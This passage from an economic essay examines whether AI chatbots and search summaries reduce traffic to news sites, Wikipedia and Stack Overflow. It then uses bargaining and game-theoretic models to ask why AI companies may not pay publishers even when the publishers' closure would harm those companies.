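A Microsoft executive wrote that the company's use of content had started a "doom loop" that would hurt both its own models and the web. The document Koebler quotes describes it as highly unusual for a product to threaten "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers". Brent Hecht, another Microsoft employee in the filing and a co-author of the data-strike simulations described earlier, argued that language models threaten creators' livelihoods because no money goes back to the creators.

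The publishers' lawyers chose these remarks, which are opinions and forecasts, but the filing also includes data on click-through rates. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, report that these rates for the Times's and the Daily News's sites were 83% to 93% lower in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot than in its Bing search engine.

That is a huge difference, but the share of readers the newspapers lost also depends on how much of their traffic came from Bing and how many of those searches moved to Copilot. If Bing supplies 5% of a newspaper's visits, a fifth of those searches move to Copilot, and about 88% of the visits they would have produced disappear, the newspaper loses roughly 0.9% of its visits (5% × 20% × 88%). The loss is smaller if some people ask Copilot questions they would never have typed into Bing.

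Avi Goldfarb's study for OpenAI measured visits directly, using data on individual people, and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect. He had too little of this data for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he examined their overall traffic and again found no effect. OpenAI told the court that the publishers' experts had criticised his analysis but offered no empirical analysis of their own.

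OpenAI paid for Goldfarb's study, and the public version of its brief blacks out the traffic figures, so outsiders can't judge how large an effect he could have missed. Still, his finding is compatible with Microsoft's click-through rates. People may rarely click chatbot links but visit the Times as often as before, out of habit or because they subscribe. Smaller sites may do worse. Padilla and colleagues (2025) found that people who adopt chatbots do less ordinary searching and visit smaller websites less.

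Google's AI Overviews are a bigger threat to most sites because they appear where people already search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Links inside the summaries replace few of those lost clicks. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which followed 900 American adults for a month, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews.

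*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found a smaller effect on Wikipedia. Google gave all American users AI Overviews in May 2024 but had not yet launched them in Germany or France, so the study compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and about 530,000 with their French versions, before and after the launch. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month.

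Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If Americans accounted for the whole decline, their visits from search fell by about 12% to 14%, still much less than 38%. The experiment lasted two weeks and involved about 1,000 people. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that it may have attracted unusually active users, and that other publishers may lose more than Wikipedia does.

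### From fewer visits to less writing

A modest loss of visits can wipe out the profit of a site with a thin margin. Suppose a recipe site earns $1 million a year from advertising and spends $920,000. Half of its visits come from Google. AI Overviews then start appearing on half of the searches that bring those visits, and the Overviews reduce clicks on those searches by 38%. The site loses 9.5% of its visits and, if advertising revenue falls in proportion, $95,000 a year. That turns an $80,000 profit into a $15,000 loss, so the owner will probably have to cut spending.

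Some site owners report much larger losses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* mentions The Planet D, a travel blog that shut down after losing 90% of its traffic, and the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for losing 70% of its advertising revenue. These are extreme cases, and the owners may not be able to separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of Google's other changes to search. A survey of premium publishers by their trade body, Digital Content Next, found that over eight weeks in mid-2025, visits from Google were down a median of 10% from a year earlier.

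The news industry's financial problems are older than ChatGPT, as OpenAI points out. Northwestern University's journalism school counted almost 2,900 American newspapers lost between 2005 and 2023, nearly all of them before chatbots were common. AI could still do harm, since a publisher that has already lost most of its advertising is easier to push into closing. But the earlier decline makes it hard to say how much of any further decline AI has caused.

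The clearest evidence that AI can reduce the supply of writing comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared its activity with that of forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. These were similar programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

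Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to Russian, Chinese and mathematics forums, whose users were less likely to turn to ChatGPT. The fall was larger for the most widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT presumably had the most training data. The remaining posts got similar ratings from other users, and experienced contributors cut back about as much as beginners did, so the lost posts weren't just bad or repetitive questions. The researchers regard 25% as a lower bound because some people in Russia and China got access to ChatGPT and some people used it for mathematics.

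Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, also found that visits and questions declined on Stack Overflow, but they found no decline in Reddit's programming communities. They think people stay on Reddit partly for the social contact. In their data, newer users accounted for most of Stack Overflow's decline, which conflicts with the other study's finding about experienced contributors. AI search may help some forums. Zhang and co-authors' 2026 study, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that Reddit communities had more comments and commenters after being exposed to AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit.

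News is different because most of its writers are employees. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied news publishers over the 18 months between the release of ChatGPT and the launch of AI Overviews. They used archived copies of the publishers' sites to estimate how much they published, and job advertisements to see whom they wanted to hire. The publishers didn't increase their output of text, but added more images and interactive features. Advertisements for editorial jobs did not drop suddenly, and they rose as a share of the publishers' job advertisements.

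These results suggest that ChatGPT did not quickly shrink the newsrooms in the sample, but they are weak evidence about what has happened since. Zhao and Berman found that visits from search engines were stable until May 2024 and fell afterwards, so their main analysis ends just as the larger losses began. Job advertisements also don't show how many journalists a newspaper has laid off. The paper is a revision of the study cited earlier on blocking AI crawlers, and it lowers the estimated loss of total traffic from blocking from 23% to about 7%. The estimated loss of human visitors is also about 7%, but it is too imprecise to rule out no loss.

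Many people and organizations will keep writing even if AI reduces their traffic. Companies publish manuals, governments publish statistics, and academics need publications to get jobs. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that Wikipedia articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles after ChatGPT's release, but the evidence that volunteers edited them less was weaker. The writing most at risk is probably the kind that costs money to produce and depends on ads shown to casual visitors, such as product tests and some local news.

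### How much worse AI answers would get

When a publisher closes, an AI company keeps its copies of the old text, which also protect it against model collapse. It loses new material, but may partly replace that with what its own customers write. A programmer who once asked about an error message on Stack Overflow now pastes it into ChatGPT, where OpenAI can see the exchange but other AI companies and the public can't.

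In this case, as public writing declined, useful data that a forum could have licensed went instead to an AI company, which gets it along with its customers' subscription fees. The data is an imperfect replacement for forum posts because a programmer may fix a problem and never tell ChatGPT how, whereas the best answers on Stack Overflow came from people who already knew the solution. But the shift shows that less public writing doesn't automatically give more leverage to those who still write in public.

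If no reporter attends a court hearing, conversations with users cannot replace the missing report. When a town's newspaper closes, an AI product will have less information about the town, or may base an answer on a press release from the town council. Users will often not notice. An AI company loses money only if enough of them become dissatisfied and leave, and they may have no better product to switch to, because competing products have lost the same newspaper.

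### Why shared harm may not lead to payment

Suppose a few hundred local newspapers will close unless they get an extra $60 million a year. Five AI companies use their reporting, and each would lose $30 million a year if the newspapers closed. Together, the companies could spend $60 million to avoid losing $150 million. But a company that paid the whole sum alone would spend $60 million to avoid losing $30 million, and its four competitors would benefit for free.

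The five companies could each pay $12 million. If four have promised to pay, the fifth should too, because paying $12 million saves it $30 million. If none has promised, a company that pays alone wastes its money, because the newspapers will close anyway. So once all five are paying, or none is, no company gains by switching alone. A contract that takes effect only when all five sign would help, but competition law may stop rival buyers from agreeing on what to pay a supplier, and each company would prefer a deal in which the other four paid $15 million each.

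Selling access might seem to solve the problem, since publishers could shut out any company that didn't pay. The difficulty is that a refusal usually hurts an AI company less than a closure. While the newspapers are still publishing, broadcasters and other websites repeat their main findings, and an AI company can use those versions. If the newspapers close, there is nothing to repeat. Suppose that being shut out costs each company only $10 million:

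| What the newspapers do | Each AI company loses | All five lose |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse access but keep publishing | $10 million | $50 million |
| Close | $30 million | $150 million |

Under an even split, each company pays half of the $10 million that a refusal would cost it. The newspapers get $25 million in total, $35 million less than they need to stay open, so they close. The companies then lose $150 million, even though each negotiated sensibly. The newspapers could ask for more if they could convince a company that its own payment would decide whether they survived. That is hard with five buyers, especially for publishers that have been predicting their own closure for years.

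A dominant AI company would have more reason to pay. If one company bore 60% of the $150 million loss, or $90 million, it would gain by paying the full $60 million itself. Google is the obvious candidate because of its position in search, but it found no measurable loss of advertising revenue when it removed news in a European test. A company will support the writing alone only if it is both large and dependent on that writing.

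*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) describes a case in which paying creators is profitable. In its model, creators on a platform can make something by hand or generate it with AI at no cost. Generated work leaves some subjects with too much content and others with too little, so people enjoy the platform less. By paying some creators extra, the platform gets more of the valuable handmade work and increases its profit, because it keeps a share of the revenue that happier users bring in. An AI company that subsidised a public website, by contrast, would share the benefit with every competitor that could read the site.

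AI companies may start offering more for new writing only after the publishers who produced it have closed. Suppose a newspaper loses $1 million a year and has $2 million in reserves, so it closes after two years. If customers start leaving AI products in the fourth year because of poor local answers, the companies may then offer good money for local reporting, but the newspaper is gone and its reporters have found other work. A new newspaper would have to hire staff and build contacts, which may cost more than keeping the old one open would have.

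### When scarcity helps the remaining writers

Scarcity can still help the remaining owners. In the 100-archive example, an owner negotiating alone gets only $0.42 million because 99 others offer much the same thing. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens if some of the archives disappear.

| Archives left | Company's earnings | Each surviving owner gets | All surviving owners get |
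|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 909 | 0.42 | 42 |
| 50 | 833 | 1.4 | 71 |
| 10 | 500 | 13 | 132 |

If half of the 100 archives disappear, each remaining owner earns more than three times as much as before. If only ten remain, their owners together earn three times what all 100 did, although the AI company earns much less.

This happens only if the company loses access to the archives that disappear. If it kept copies of the other 50, each surviving archive is as easy to replace as before, and its owner still gets 0.42. Scarcity can therefore raise the price of new reporting much more than the price of old text.

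To gain bargaining power, surviving publishers must also cover the same subjects as those that closed. When a town's second newspaper closes, the first may become the only source on the council's decisions, but it gains nothing when a newspaper 500 miles away closes. In national news, a scoop may stay exclusive for longer when there are fewer rivals, so the newspaper that published it controls more of its value.

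The price also has a limit. If surviving publishers charged more than it costs to run a newsroom, an AI company could hire its own reporters, as AI companies already hire doctors and programmers to write training material. New publishers could also enter the market. The limit is well above what most publishers earn from AI today, so a surviving publisher might do well for years before reaching it. But the survivors are likely to be publishers with loyal subscribers or rich owners, who need the money least, and the higher price doesn't help a freelance writer who has already changed careers.

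### A model in which leaving works

In the marketplace model by Luo and colleagues, described earlier, the risk of losing one of two creators does change a company's behaviour. Customers choose work based on its price, its quality and how well it fits their tastes, and the platform's AI system can match those tastes exactly. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI work. If a creator can't cover her costs, she leaves and the platform loses her training data.

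The table uses the values from the researchers' illustration, in which creators receive 30% of the revenue from their sales. The results come from the researchers' formulas, scaled to 1,000 customers and to dollars. In the last column, the platform must also give the creators 30% of its AI revenue, split equally. Incomes are before the creators' costs.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, payment required |
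|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of AI work | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Stronger creator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |

If creators aren't paid for training, the platform keeps the price of their work low enough for the weaker creator to make 49 sales and earn $52, which exactly covers her costs. Her ability to leave protects her from a loss but doesn't earn her a profit. If the underlying AI improves, the platform raises the price of AI work and keeps the entire gain.

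When a rule requires payment, the weaker creator sells nothing, but both creators earn more, and their incomes grow as AI improves. Customers are worse off because the creators' work costs more, and the platform makes less profit than it would without the rule.

The weaker creator gets the $763 because a rule fixes the creators' share at 30%, not because of her bargaining power. Her threat to leave was worth $52. With these values, though, the platform would choose to pay without a rule if the creators' costs were about 64% higher. It would then have to give up so many AI sales to keep the weaker creator in business that sharing the revenue would be cheaper. In that case, the supply-decline argument works as its supporters expect, because the creator really would leave, the platform knows this in advance, and the platform bears the loss itself.

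The open web rarely meets these conditions, mainly because AI companies keep their old copies. Luo and colleagues say that their assumption fits best when a training licence must be renewed or when creators keep producing new work, and that permanent rights to old work would weaken the platform's reason to protect creators' sales. A publisher that supplies new articles through a private feed, under a contract requiring their deletion when it expires, would come fairly close to meeting the conditions, but a novelist whose books are already in a training collection would not.

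The model also has only two creators, and the platform's AI earns nothing without their data. On the web, an AI company can lose thousands of writers before most users notice. Even in the model, a creator whose data adds little may not earn enough to cover her costs if the platform pays creators according to how much their data improves the AI system instead of splitting the money equally.

The platform in the model controls the price of the creators' own work. OpenAI doesn't control the price of a newspaper's subscriptions, so it can't protect the newspaper's sales even if it wants to. Google has more influence because it sends websites many of their readers and decides when an AI summary appears above their links. If Google feared losing sites it couldn't replace, it could show fewer summaries on the searches that bring them readers. Based on the model, Google might then send those sites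 just enough readers to stay open, while paying them nothing for their text.
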